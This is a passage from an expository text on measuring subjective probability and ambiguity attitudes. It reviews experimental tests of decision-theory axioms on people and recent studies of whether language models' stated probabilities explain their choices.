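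That number is the matching probability, so the mechanism has the strengths and weaknesses of matching. It works for any agent, whatever its utility, that prefers better chances and treats the event like a known chance, but the example agent will state 0.40 for A. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) measures people's confidence in their own estimates through a similar comparison with known chances of winning \$3, and calls ambiguity neutrality its most substantial assumption. Schmidt mentions that Subir Bose and Arup Daripa extended Karni's mechanism to alpha-maxmin agents.

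### Paying for one choice at random

To measure several probabilities, the observer needs many choices, and the agent needs a reason to take each one seriously. If the observer pays for every choice, the choices form a portfolio, and the agent's second bet depends on its first. Experimenters therefore usually pay for one choice drawn at random. For example, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and their colleagues recorded 364 choices from each participant and paid for one.

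*Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) proves that this is essentially the only payment scheme that gives people a reason to answer truthfully if we assume only statewise monotonicity. Here this means that if someone replaces one of their answers with an option they like better, they also like the whole set of answers better. An agent that dislikes ambiguity may violate this assumption, even though it sounds hard to deny.

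An observer offers the example agent two choices, one between a bet on A and a known 45% chance of the prize, and the other between a bet against A and the same known chance. A fair coin flip determines which choice counts. The agent values each bet alone at only 0.40, so if it considers the choices separately, it should take the known chance both times. But taking both bets gives it exactly a 50% chance of winning, rather than 45%, because one of the two bets wins whether or not A happens, and the coin is equally likely to select either. An agent that considers the choices together will therefore take both bets. It would do the same if the known chance were 49%, so the observer would conclude that both matching probabilities are about 0.50 and see no sign of ambiguity aversion.

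An agent hedges in this way only if it imagines the event being settled before the coin lands, in which case the coin protects it completely. If it imagines the coin landing first, it faces a single bet worth 0.40 to it either way and has no hedge. A second paper by Baillon, Halevy and Li, *Experimental elicitation of ambiguity attitude using the random incentive system* (2022), therefore suggests randomly selecting the choice that counts before the agent makes any choices.

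Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, tested whether people choose differently when they make two choices and only one, drawn at random, is paid. One bag held a red and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag gave up 20 cents of the prize to avoid the unknown. In the group that picked a colour and made a single choice, 50% took the known bag. Other groups chose once for each colour. Only 29% took the known bag both times when the paid choice was drawn before they chose, and 25% when it was drawn afterwards, which was not a significant difference.

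The four combinations of answers were not equally common, as they should have been if participants had flipped coins. Coin flips would still have produced figures close to these, since half of the participants would have taken the known bag once and a quarter would have taken it twice. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants hedged.

The finding may not be general. In a smaller follow-up by the same researchers, the gap shrank to 11 percentage points and was only marginally significant. Aoyama and Hanaki (2024), in *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity*, repeated the original comparison with Japanese students, using groups large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. With a single choice, 35.5% avoided the unknown bag. With two choices, 45.5% did when the draw came first and 40.5%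 when it came last, so aversion was, if anything, higher with random payment. Their own design, with boxes of 20 balls, also showed no distortion. They suspect that their participants were more inclined to consider each choice separately. In other studies, the measured frequency of this habit ranges from 28% to about 70%.

So an observer can't assume that random payment is harmless or that it spoils the data. Giving each participant a single choice rules out hedging between choices, but one choice can't supply the six matches that the correction for ambiguity needs. Comparing bets from one source doesn't fully protect against hedging either. Suppose an agent chooses between betting "below" and "above" at each temperature on a list from 10° to 30°. An agent that hedges across the whole list tends to switch in the middle, because it then wins about half of its bets even if the day turns out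 extremely hot or cold. The observer could mistake the middle of the list for the agent's median.

### What each method needs

If the agent considers each choice separately, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the observer needs | Result for A, B and C | Rules it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | One source with finely divisible events | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, after enough splits | Any rule under which one probability fits all bets within the source |
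| Matching probabilities | Lotteries with known chances | 0.40, 0.28, 0.22 | Expected utility and Buchak's rule |
| Matches for and against | Known chances, and at least three events from one source | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Expected utility, Buchak's rule, and rank-dependent or alpha-maxmin rules with matches on a straight line |
| Corrected quadratic score | Reports about known chances | 0.50, 0.48, 0.42 | Expected utility; Buchak's rule only where reports aren't stuck at one half |
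| Karni's mechanism | Known chances and a random draw | 0.40, 0.28, 0.22 | Expected utility and Buchak's rule |

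## How are the axioms tested on people, and what do the tests find?

The bisection method assumes that someone who finds two events equally likely won't mind if the events' payoffs are swapped. Researchers can check this one swap at a time by offering people bets that should be equally good. They can also record dozens of choices by the same person and look for one probability that fits them all. People usually pass the single-swap checks, but hardly anyone's choices all fit one probability exactly.

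### Swapping colours and temperatures

Abdellaoui and colleagues gave 67 students bets on two urns of eight balls. The known urn held one ball of each of eight colours. The unknown urn used the same colours, but some might appear several times and others not at all. A winning bet paid €25. The students chose between each bet and a rising series of sure payments, which showed how much the bet was worth to them.

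If equal chances for every colour fit the unknown urn, the value of a bet should depend only on how many colours it covers. The experimenters compared bets that covered the same number of colours, using three single colours, four pairs and two sets of four, and found no significant differences. When they looked at each student separately, only one student's answers clearly broke the pattern, and they left that student out.

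With even chances in place, they could estimate the weight the students gave to each probability. These are some of the medians:

| Colours covered | Probability | Weight, known urn | Weight, unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

People treat the two urns significantly differently only when they bet on more than four colours. An experimenter who offered bets on one or two colours would not have detected any aversion to the unknown urn.

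Abdellaoui and colleagues measure insensitivity as one minus the slope of the straight line that best fits the weights. An expected-utility maximiser scores 0, and the example agent, whose slope is 0.6, scores 0.40. The students scored 0.19 for the known urn and 0.31 for the unknown one. The index of pessimism is the amount by which the line's weights for an event and its complement, added together, fall short of one. The example agent scores 0.20, and the students scored −0.08 for the known urn and 0.04 for the unknown one. Neither of the students' pessimism scores differs significantly from zero, although they differ from each other. The students were therefore a little more pessimistic about the unknown urn and also responded less to its number of winning colours. A single measure of ambiguity aversion would not separate these two effects.

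Nobody had a reason to favour one colour over another, so it isn't surprising that even chances fit. A second experiment used natural events, which are a harder test. In it, 62 students bet on the French stock index, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote country, all for a day about three months away. Half made hypothetical choices. In the other half, one randomly drawn student played one choice for real, with prizes of up to €1,000. The three sources and two forms of payment gave six cases.

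In each case, the experimenters used bisection to find events that should be equally likely. They then ran the two checks described earlier, on the middle half of the range and on the outermost eighths. Students also chose between bets on the second-lowest and second-highest eighths, and put a sure-money value on bets on the lower and upper halves.

Across the six cases, only one of these 24 checks failed. Students making hypothetical choices about the remote temperature gave a different midpoint when they split the middle half (p = 0.04). Abdellaoui and colleagues dropped this case as a precaution, but at the 5% level we would expect about one of 24 checks to fail by chance. The passes aren't conclusive either, because each group had only 31 students and comparisons of group averages can miss violations that go in opposite directions.

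The probabilities themselves are better evidence. For Paris, the median probabilities were close to the temperature records from 1900 to 2006. The bisection method doesn't push answers towards weather records, so the numbers probably reflect something the students believed. The match was worse for the stock index, where the students thought large changes, mostly gains, were more likely than they turned out to be that year.

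The source functions varied widely between people. One student had an insensitivity of 0.42 for known chances but between 0.75 and 0.80 for the three natural sources. Among students with real incentives, pessimism about known chances correlated strongly with pessimism about the natural sources (0.78 to 0.86). An observer who has measured someone's attitude to known chances can therefore make a reasonable guess about their attitude to other sources, but the guess may be badly wrong for a particular person.

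### Splitting an event

All the temperature events in these checks were single ranges. Baillon found that additivity can fail when events are not single ranges. The example agent has four equally likely ranges: below 15°, 15–18°, 18–21° and above 21°. The middle half, "between 15° and 21°", should be as good a bet as the outer half, "below 15° or above 21°", because each contains two of the four ranges.

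People may still prefer the outer half, because its description names two possibilities while that of the middle half leaves its two parts implicit. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler had argued that people judge an event more likely when its description lists its parts. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, Baillon's experiment confirmed this for ranges.

This preference violates P4\*. Two swaps turn a bet on the outer half into a bet on the middle half. The first moves the prize from "below 15°" to "15–18°" and leaves the prize on "above 21°" in place. The second moves the prize from "above 21°" to "18–21°". Each swap is between two equally likely events and shouldn't matter, so someone who prefers the outer half must object to at least one of them. An observer who used bisection only on single ranges would miss this violation and infer probabilities that add up to one.

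### Epstein's condition

Every choice between bets in these checks used the same two prizes, so the checks can't show whether the ranking of events survives a change of prizes, as P4 requires. Choices from budgets can. The experimenter gives someone a budget and sets a price for each point paid if it rains and each point paid if it stays dry. The person then decides how many of each to buy. Suppose someone makes these two purchases:

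| Budget | Price of a point if it rains | Price of a point if it stays dry | Points bought for rain | Points bought for dry weather | Cost after swapping the two amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| 80 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 70 |

With the small budget, the person buys more of the expensive points, which are the points for rain. They could have swapped the amounts, taking 3 points for rain and 8 for dry weather, and saved 5. If only probabilities matter to them, they must think rain is more likely, since otherwise the swap would have given them at least as good a chance of the larger amount for less money. With the large budget, the points for dry weather are the expensive ones, and the person buys more of those. By the same reasoning, they must think dry weather is more likely, so no probability of rain fits both purchases.

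In 2000 the economist Larry Epstein turned this argument into a general condition, which Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, explains in the same way. Write $p_s$ for the price of a payment in state $s$ and $x_s$ for the amount bought. If a single probability guides the choices, there can't be two purchases, $k$ and $k'$, and two states, $s$ and $t$, such that

$$p_t^k\ge p_s^k,\quad x_t^k>x_s^k\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_s^{k'}\ge p_t^{k'},\quad x_s^{k'}>x_t^{k'},$$

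with at least one of the price inequalities strict. In the first purchase, swapping the amounts would save $(p_t-p_s)(x_t-x_s)$, which is never negative.

Epstein's condition is closely related to the axioms of comparative probability. In the example, the person prefers 8 on rain and 3 on dry weather to the reverse, but prefers 20 on dry weather and 10 on rain to the reverse, which violates P4. When there are other states, the payoffs in those states can also differ between the two purchases, so a failure of the condition violates P4\*.

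The choices in the example fit some utility function over pairs of payoffs, because the person couldn't have afforded the large purchase with the small budget. So the person isn't necessarily confused, but no single probability explains both purchases.

A person who passes the condition may still not be probabilistically sophisticated, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. When Echenique wrote his survey, finding a necessary and sufficient condition was still an open problem.

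### Budgets with two events at a time

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested Epstein's condition on 127 students in a laboratory and on an online panel of American adults. The main panel analysis covers the 501 people who used a desktop or laptop. Both groups bet on whether a simulated stock price would rise, fall or stay about the same. The students also bet on the color of a chip drawn from a bag of 30 blue, yellow and red chips in unknown proportions.

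There were three possible results, but each question combined two of them. In ten budgets, participants divided money between blue and "yellow or red". In another ten, they divided it between "blue or yellow" and red. The stock questions had the same structure. To pass the test for probabilistic sophistication, participants had to satisfy Epstein's condition in both sets. They also had to satisfy event monotonicity by putting at least as much money on "blue or yellow" as on blue alone when the prices were the same.

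In the laboratory, each participant received a sealed envelope on arrival containing the number of the question they would be paid for. This follows the advice to draw the paid question before people start choosing.

| Share of people whose choices pass | Bag, laboratory | Stock, laboratory | Stock, panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 67% | 58% | 44% |
| Epstein's condition and event monotonicity | 62% | 48% | 40% |
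| The same test on choices resampled from different people | 52% | 39–40% | 27–28% |
| Expected utility | under 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Maxmin | under 10% | 0% | 2% |

The third row shows that the test is easy to pass, so the second row is less encouraging than it looks. For the third row, Echenique and colleagues created imaginary participants by taking the choice for each budget from a randomly selected real participant. No single probability underlies these composite participants' choices, yet they pass almost as often as real people. Even simulated participants who chose completely at random passed 19% of the time.

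Someone choosing at random will pass each set about half the time, because only one budget in each set can contradict the others. In the ten budgets with blue on one side, points on blue are cheaper than points on "yellow or red" in nine and the same price in the tenth. Buying more of the cheaper points is not evidence about likelihood, so two choices can contradict each other only if one comes from the tenth budget. In the other set, points on "blue or yellow" are more expensive in nine budgets and cheaper in one, so again only that one can contradict the rest.

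A more basic limitation is that, within each set, participants only compare an event with its complement. The second agent would therefore pass, even though its weights fit no probability. It always ranks "B or C" above A and "A or B" above C, whatever the prizes, and it gives "A or B" more weight than A. It goes wrong only when it compares A with B directly and then compares "A or C" with "B or C", which no question in this experiment allows.

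The failures are more informative. Someone who fails Epstein's condition within one set of budgets has reversed their ranking of an event and its complement when the prizes changed, which directly violates P4. In the laboratory, between 17% and 27% of participants did this, depending on the task and the set. In the panel, 33% did it in the questions that compared a price rise with the other two results, and 21% in those that compared a price fall with the other two. Some of these failures will be slips, since one careless answer to the decisive budget can be enough to fail. But P4 is a very weak axiom, so these failure rates are not negligible.

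Almost nobody passed the test for expected utility or the test for maxmin, and only one participant's choices fitted maxmin but not expected utility. Both tests assume that people are risk-averse or risk-neutral, so someone who seeks risk could fail them while still maximising expected utility.

The same participants answered three versions of a standard Ellsberg question, in which the known bag paid slightly more than the unknown one, the same, or slightly less. In the laboratory, 44% chose the known bag all three times. Echenique and colleagues found no simple relationship between choosing this way and how far someone departed from expected utility in the budget task. An Ellsberg choice is therefore a poor guide to how someone will depart from expected utility elsewhere.

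### Measuring near misses

On a pass-or-fail test, one slip of a slider counts the same as fifty random answers. Economists therefore often use an efficiency index that Sydney Afriat introduced around 1970. To compute it, we shrink every budget to the same fraction $e$ of its original size and check whether some utility function of the right kind makes each actual purchase at least as good as everything the person could still have afforded. The score is the largest fraction that works. A score of 0.95 means that the person's choices fit the model if we allow the person to waste up to 5% of each budget.

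The two purchases in the rain example score 1 for having some utility function, since they don't contradict each other. For probabilistic sophistication, the score depends on the probability:

- If rain is more likely, the small purchase makes sense, but the large one is a mistake. The person could have had a better gamble for 70 instead of 80, so the score is 70/80 = 0.875.
- If dry weather is at least as likely as rain, the small purchase is a mistake. An equally good or better gamble cost 25 instead of 30, so the score is about 0.83.

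The best score that any probability can achieve is therefore 0.875.

In Echenique and colleagues' experiments, people's choices were largely consistent with maximizing some utility function, with average scores above 0.98 in the laboratory and of 0.97 in the panel. Expected utility did much worse on a different measure, based on how badly people would have to misperceive prices for the theory to fit, where 0 is a perfect fit. The average distance was about 1.5 for the laboratory stock task and 1.6 for the panel, compared with 1.7 for simulated people choosing at random. The real and random distributions differ significantly, but people were only slightly closer to the theory on average. Allowing a set of priors reduced the panel's average distance only from 1.610 to 1.603.

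### Fifty budgets with three states

Dembo and colleagues use efficiency scores to compare whole models of choice. Their data come from an experiment that David Ahn and others published in 2014, in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets. With each budget, people could buy separate payments for three states. They knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two.

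A single probability that treats the two unknown states alike must give each of the three states 1/3. To fit probabilistic sophistication, a person's 50 purchases must come from a utility function that increases with the amount of money paid in any state and stays the same when the amounts are swapped between states. Expected utility adds further restrictions.

Models with several priors need less symmetry. Dembo and colleagues define a broad class of utility functions that treat the two unknown states alike and rank better chances higher wherever the chances are known. Maxmin, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model all belong to this class when their priors are symmetric between the unknown states, so none of them can score higher than the class as a whole. They also tested alpha-maxmin separately.

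| Model | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Probabilistic sophistication | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Alpha-maxmin | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| The better of the previous two for each person | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Whole multiple-prior class | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

Nobody's choices perfectly fit expected utility or probabilistic sophistication, and only one person's choices perfectly fit the multiple-prior class. But 134 of the 154 people made choices that didn't perfectly fit any utility function, so most would have failed an exact test of any model.

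Some people's choices follow an obvious pattern. One participant spent nearly equal amounts on each state, as an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would, and scored 0.991 for expected utility. Another almost always bought the same number of points for the two unknown states, so that their payoff didn't depend on which one occurred. They scored only 0.66 for expected utility, but 0.85 for alpha-maxmin and 0.93 for the multiple-prior class.

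Alpha-maxmin fitted better for about as many people (66) as probabilistic sophistication did (69), and the two scored equally for 19. The best-fitting version of alpha-maxmin usually had only mild aversion to ambiguity. Nearly everyone's best value of $\alpha$ was below 0.65, and $\alpha=0.5$ is the same as expected utility if the set of priors contains every possible split between the unknown states. With $\alpha=0.55$, the unknown state that pays less gets a weight of 0.37 and the one that pays more gets 0.30, instead of 1/3 each.

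A person might score low on probabilistic sophistication because they thought one unknown state was more likely than the other. Dembo and colleagues checked this by repeating the single-prior tests with other probabilities, and found that equal probabilities fitted about as well as any others.

### What people do when they know the probabilities

Dembo and colleagues also ran the same experiment with 168 people who knew that each of the three states had a probability of 1/3. The distributions of scores for expected utility, probabilistic sophistication and having some utility function did not differ significantly from those in the experiment with unknown chances.

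An observer shouldn't take a low score for probabilistic sophistication as a sign that someone has no credences, because people who have just been told the probabilities score about as low as people who have to form their own. Much of the misfit must come from inattention, confusion or unsystematic choice, which affect both groups.

Dembo and colleagues nevertheless argue that multiple priors describe a real pattern in people's choices. A broader class of models always scores at least as high as a narrower one it contains, so they needed to know how much of the improvement from allowing multiple priors was automatic. They simulated people who chose at random, subject to reaching a given score for probabilistic sophistication. At each level of that score, moving to the multiple-prior class improved real people's scores more than simulated people's, which suggests that real people depart from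 a single probability systematically.

The improvement may not come entirely from ambiguity. One participant tended to equalise the payoffs of any two states, including the state whose probability was known. Dembo and colleagues interpret this as pessimism, which could also occur when all the probabilities are known. Alpha-maxmin still raises this person's score from 0.75 to 0.85. The people who knew all three probabilities would be a useful control, because any gain from multiple priors in their data couldn't reflect ambiguity, but Dembo and colleagues don't calculate the multiple-prior score for that group.

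### Why the two budget studies seem to disagree

In Echenique and colleagues' experiments, 40% to 62% of people passed the test for probabilistic sophistication. In Dembo and colleagues' data, nobody fitted it perfectly. The tests are very different, so people in one experiment weren't necessarily more consistent than people in the other.

Two purchases violate Epstein's condition if they imply opposite rankings of the same two events. Dembo and colleagues require a single utility function to explain all 50 purchases, so longer chains of choices can also cause a contradiction. Suppose someone chooses $f$ when they could have afforded a rearrangement of $g$, chooses $g$ when they could have afforded a rearrangement of $h$, and chooses $h$ when they could have afforded $f$ with money left over. No probabilistically sophisticated agent with even chances would do this, but the purchases may still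 satisfy Epstein's condition. The prices also varied at random, so any of the three states could be the most expensive, and many more pairs of budgets could conflict.

The results on multiple priors are harder to reconcile. Maxmin explained almost nothing in Echenique and colleagues' data, while in Dembo and colleagues' data the multiple-prior class raised the share of people scoring above 0.9 from 28.6% to 68.2%. But that class is much broader than maxmin. Alpha-maxmin alone raised the share to only 39.6%, a gain of 11 percentage points. This gain is the fairer comparison with the maxmin result because, with the sets of priors in Dembo and colleagues' experiment, alpha-maxmin makes the same choices as maxmin with a narrower set whenever $\alpha$ is above one half.

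The designs may explain some of the remaining difference. In Dembo and colleagues' data, one state had a known probability and the others did not, and how people treated the known state helps to separate ambiguity aversion from risk aversion. In Echenique and colleagues' experiments, the probabilities of all three states were unknown. Many participants chose payoffs that were close to equal, which could reflect either kind of aversion.

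### Slips, or no preference at all?

Most people in Dembo and colleagues' data contradicted themselves directly. They bought one bundle when they could have afforded another, and on a different occasion bought the second when they could have afforded the first. The median person made four such pairs of choices, and everyone who violated utility maximisation made at least one.

Dembo and colleagues interpret these pairs as failures of completeness, the part of P1 that says an agent can compare any two acts. The pairs alone can't establish this, because a person who chose by mistake could produce the same pairs. The contradictions were also small, since shrinking the budgets by less than 4% removed all of them for the median person.

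In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) try to distinguish slips from an inability to compare. Participants see two shapes and can win money by betting on the larger one. They can choose a bet themselves or let chance choose, with odds they set. They also report a matching probability for each bet, either as a single number or as a range. If the experimenter draws a known chance of winning that falls within the range, a coin flip decides whether the participant gets the bet or the known chance.

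An expected-utility maximiser should report a single number for each shape, and the two numbers should add up to one. It should leave the choice between the shapes to chance only if both numbers are 0.5. A maxmin agent should also report single numbers, but they may add up to less than one. If a participant reported a range from 0.45 to 0.55 for both shapes and let a fair coin choose between them, that answer would fit neither rule. It would also conflict with much more general models of complete preferences.

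Many choices in the experiment fitted expected utility. The rest almost always conflicted with the common multiple-prior models too, and often with a very general class of complete preferences. Participants tended to take longer in rounds where they reported a range, which we wouldn't expect if they were answering carelessly. Halevy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes can't rank the two bets.

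If they are right, forced choices can mislead an observer. Someone who can't compare a bet on rain with a bet on snow must still pick one, and the observer will record a ranking that doesn't exist. Savage's small bonus can help detect this. An indifferent person will switch to the other bet for any bonus. Someone who can't compare the bets may refuse and, if given the other bet to start with, may also refuse a bonus to switch to the one they first picked. An observer who tries the bonus in only one direction will mistake that person for someone with a strict preference.

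### What finite data leave open

Even a person who passed all these tests might not have a probability in the sense of the Machina–Schmeidler theorem. The axioms cover every possible act, and P6 requires the person to go on distinguishing events however finely we divide them. Fifty choices can refute P4\* but can't establish it, and they can't settle P6 either way.

Afriat's theorem shows that if a finite set of purchases from budgets fits any utility function for which there is always a better bundle nearby, it also fits one that is concave and always increases with each payoff. A person's actual utility function might have neither property, and no finite set of such purchases could reveal that.

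A finite experiment can sometimes distinguish probabilistic sophistication from expected utility. Echenique describes data that he and Kota Saito constructed in 2015 to fit the first but not the second. But finding a model that fits a person's choices is easier than finding out which model the person follows.

Finding the probability itself can be even harder. If the person with a budget of 30 who bought 8 points for rain and 3 for dry weather is probabilistically sophisticated, their credence in rain must be above one half, but it could be 0.51 or 0.99. More purchases of this kind won't narrow the range, because with only two states, a preference for better chances has the same implications for every probability of rain between one half and one, and we can choose the function $V$ to fit the rest. Under expected utility, further purchases could narrow it, because the rate at which the person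 will trade small amounts of rain money for dry money near equal payoffs depends directly on the odds. Without expected utility, the observer needs smaller events to compare with rain, such as ranges of rainfall or sequences of coin tosses that the person treats as part of the same source.

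## Do language models choose as if they held degrees of belief?

A researcher can ask a language model thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. That would make models good subjects for the tests that economists run on people, but researchers have rarely offered them the kinds of bets the axioms cover. Most researchers ask a model for a probability, ask it separately for a decision, and check whether the two are consistent.

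### Do stated probabilities account for decisions?

Yamin and colleagues set two conditions for treating a stated probability as the belief behind a model's actions. One is that the action adds no information about the outcome once we know the stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only 20 of them, and those 20 turn out to have it more often than the rest. The decisions then reflect information about the patients that the stated 30% doesn't capture.

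The other condition is that choices move with the stated probability. Let $q_a(p)$ be the chance that the model takes action $a$ when it states a probability $p$, and let $d_a$ be how much more the action is worth if the patient has the disease than if not. Then

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

must not fall as $p$ rises. The observer doesn't need to know the model's utilities, because the condition only requires that some values of $d_a$, not all equal, make this true.

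On the data collected, an agent that meets both conditions is indistinguishable from one that believes the stated probability and roughly maximises expected utility. A rough maximiser may choose at random but favour better options, or balance expected utility against staying close to a default policy. Yamin and colleagues also include some ambiguity-averse agents, but these consider the worst case over possible utility functions, whereas a maxmin agent considers it over several probabilities for the disease.

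The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and children with fever or persistent crying, with 200 patients per task and five repetitions. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the condition on information, some by a large margin and others trivially. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by an average of 16% in the heart task but only 2% in the fever task. The average reduction was 15% for Llama and about 5% for both DeepSeek and GPT-5 with high effort. Nine combinations clearly met the condition on choices, six were compatible with it, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

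The failures could occur even if the models always reported their current credences honestly and acted on them. Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the action in separate conversations, so that neither answer can affect the other. If a model's credence varies between conversations, the stated probability only approximates the credence behind the action, so the action can carry extra information about the outcome.

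### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

To deal with this, Smolin and Wilder treat every answer as a noisy measurement of the belief. They use 500 cases in each of three domains. The questions are whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and whether one version of a social science survey will produce a higher average response than another.

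For each case, the model answers 16 prompts. Three ask how likely the event is, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 also ask for a decision but specify when to act:

- Four tell the model to act if the probability is above a given threshold.
- Four offer a bet that gains $r$ points if the event occurs and loses one point if it doesn't.
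- Four say that a miss costs $r$ times as much as a false alarm.

For each of the four values of $r$, an agent that maximises expected points should have the same threshold however the prompt is worded.

The hypothesis is that a single hidden number $z$ lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision prompt $j$, the log-odds of acting are

$$\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

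The model's threshold is the value of $z$ at which it acts half the time. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the stated probability varies around $z$.

They fitted this to some cases and tested it on others, either inferring $z$ from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, or inferring it from the decisions to predict the answers. For the most capable of the nine models they compared, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

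The predictions also held for domains and kinds of prompt left out of the fitting, where they explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance for the most capable models. For the best models, a single stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers together, but it was a much poorer substitute for weak models.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's actions carry no further information about the outcome once the hidden number is known. For highly capable models, the average violation of this condition was below 5% in relative terms. This test is easier to pass than the one with stated probabilities, because the researchers infer the hidden number partly from the decisions it is supposed to explain.

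This is good evidence that one number per case summarises what capable models do in these tasks. The result was far from guaranteed, and it largely did not hold for the weaker models. But a number that predicts choices may be a decision weight rather than a credence.

### What if the weights don't add up?

An agent with linear utility accepts a bet that gains $r$ or loses 1 when $rW(E)-(1-W(E))\ge 0$, or

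$$W(E)\ge\frac{1}{r+1}.$$

The example agent has $W=0.1+0.6p$, with steep ends below 0.05 and above 0.95. For $r=2$ it therefore switches at a credence of $(0.333-0.1)/0.6=0.389$. We can also work out when it would act if the prompt specified the costs of errors instead:

| $r$ | Threshold under expected utility | Example agent, bet | Example agent, error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.389 | 0.167 |
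| 4 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.034 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| 19 | 0.050 | 0.019 | 0.008 |

The agent is too cautious about the bet at two to one and too eager about the others, because its curve crosses the diagonal at 0.25. Smolin and Wilder's main model would predict these choices no less accurately, because it estimates $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ separately for every prompt and would fit a threshold of 0.389 where the instructions imply 0.333. We therefore can't infer from high accuracy in that analysis whether the weights are additive.

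The version that generalises across prompts is more demanding because it allows only one common shift in log-odds from the instructed thresholds. The example agent's bets would need an upward shift at $r=2$ and a downward shift at the other three values. The good results for capable models are therefore some evidence against a distortion this strong, though 20% to 40% of the variance remains unexplained.

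Smolin and Wilder's prompts include no bets *against* the event. The prompts about error penalties partly make up for this. Declining a bet pays zero either way, but deciding not to screen a patient loses nothing if the patient is healthy and $r$ points if the patient is ill, so it works like a bet against the disease. An agent that maximises expected points treats the betting and screening problems alike, since adding $r$ points to both options when the patient is ill turns the screening problem into the betting one. The example agent treats them differently, because the extra points change how the outcomes of not screening rank.

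The two thresholds coincide only if the weights for and against the event add up to one at that point. The example agent's weights add up to 0.8, which is why its thresholds for $r=2$ are so far apart. Smolin and Wilder found that such differences were largely absent in the strongest models, which suggests that these models aren't very pessimistic in the tasks tested. This conclusion holds even if the stated probabilities are distorted, as long as the same distorted scale applies to both kinds of prompt.

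Insensitivity could still go unnoticed if the agent states its decision weights as probabilities. The agent with the curve $0.2+0.6p$ has weights that add up to one, so it switches at a credence of 0.222 in both versions of the problem when $r=2$. If it states its credences, the observer will see that 0.222 is too low. But if it states its decision weights, it will appear to switch at exactly 0.333. The observer would find nothing wrong and take its credence of 0.2 in C to be 0.32.

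Weaker models often had higher thresholds for bets than for the other prompts, as we would expect from the example agent at $r=2$. Aversion to risk or to losing points would have the same effect, and misreading the prompt might too. The pattern across the four values of $r$ is more informative, because risk aversion should raise the threshold for every bet, while the example agent's insensitivity lowers three of the four thresholds.

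Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case a second hidden number, which made almost no difference. Under maxmin, a model could need two numbers per patient, such as the lowest and highest probability, if its range of probabilities were wide for some patients and narrow for others. One number is enough if the width of the range depends only on its centre, so the result doesn't rule out sets of priors altogether.

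The prompts also ask for reasoning before the answer, so a capable model can write down a probability, calculate $1/(r+1)$ and compare the two. Its choices then show that it can apply expected value to a number it has just produced, but it may weigh uncertainty differently when it acts without doing the calculation.

The tests by Yamin and colleagues are even less sensitive to the decision rule. Yamin and colleagues prove that their condition on information also holds for agents that distort probabilities, provided the action depends on the case only through the belief. Their condition on choices can hold for such agents too. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and deferring 0.6. An expected-utility maximiser defers when its credence is between 0.4 and 0.6. The example agent defers between 0.167 and 0.833, because it needs a weight of 0.6 before it will choose a diagnosis.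 Its choices still move in the right direction as its credence rises, and they are the same as those of an expected-utility maximiser that values deferring at 0.833.

Some models may bet in ways that contradict what they say. Pal and colleagues tested in 2025 whether language models bet in the direction of their beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder cite the work for the argument that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent. But a model that bets against its stated belief may still have a credence. Suppose the example agent has a credence of 0.8 in an event, and a bet on the event costs 0.75 while a bet against it costs 0.25. The agent values these bets at 0.58 and 0.22, so it expects to be 0.17 worse off with the first and 0.03 worse off with the second. If it must take one, it will bet against the event, even though the price of the bet on the event is below its credence.

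### Ellsberg's urns and known chances

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several small open models on a version of Ellsberg's two-urn problem. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from either urn paid the same prize. The researchers varied the prize and the order of the options.

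Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time. An apparent exception, Olmo3-7B Instruct, was largely following the order in which the urns appeared. For comparison, *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 Ellsberg experiments on people in which the median share of ambiguity-averse participants was 59%.

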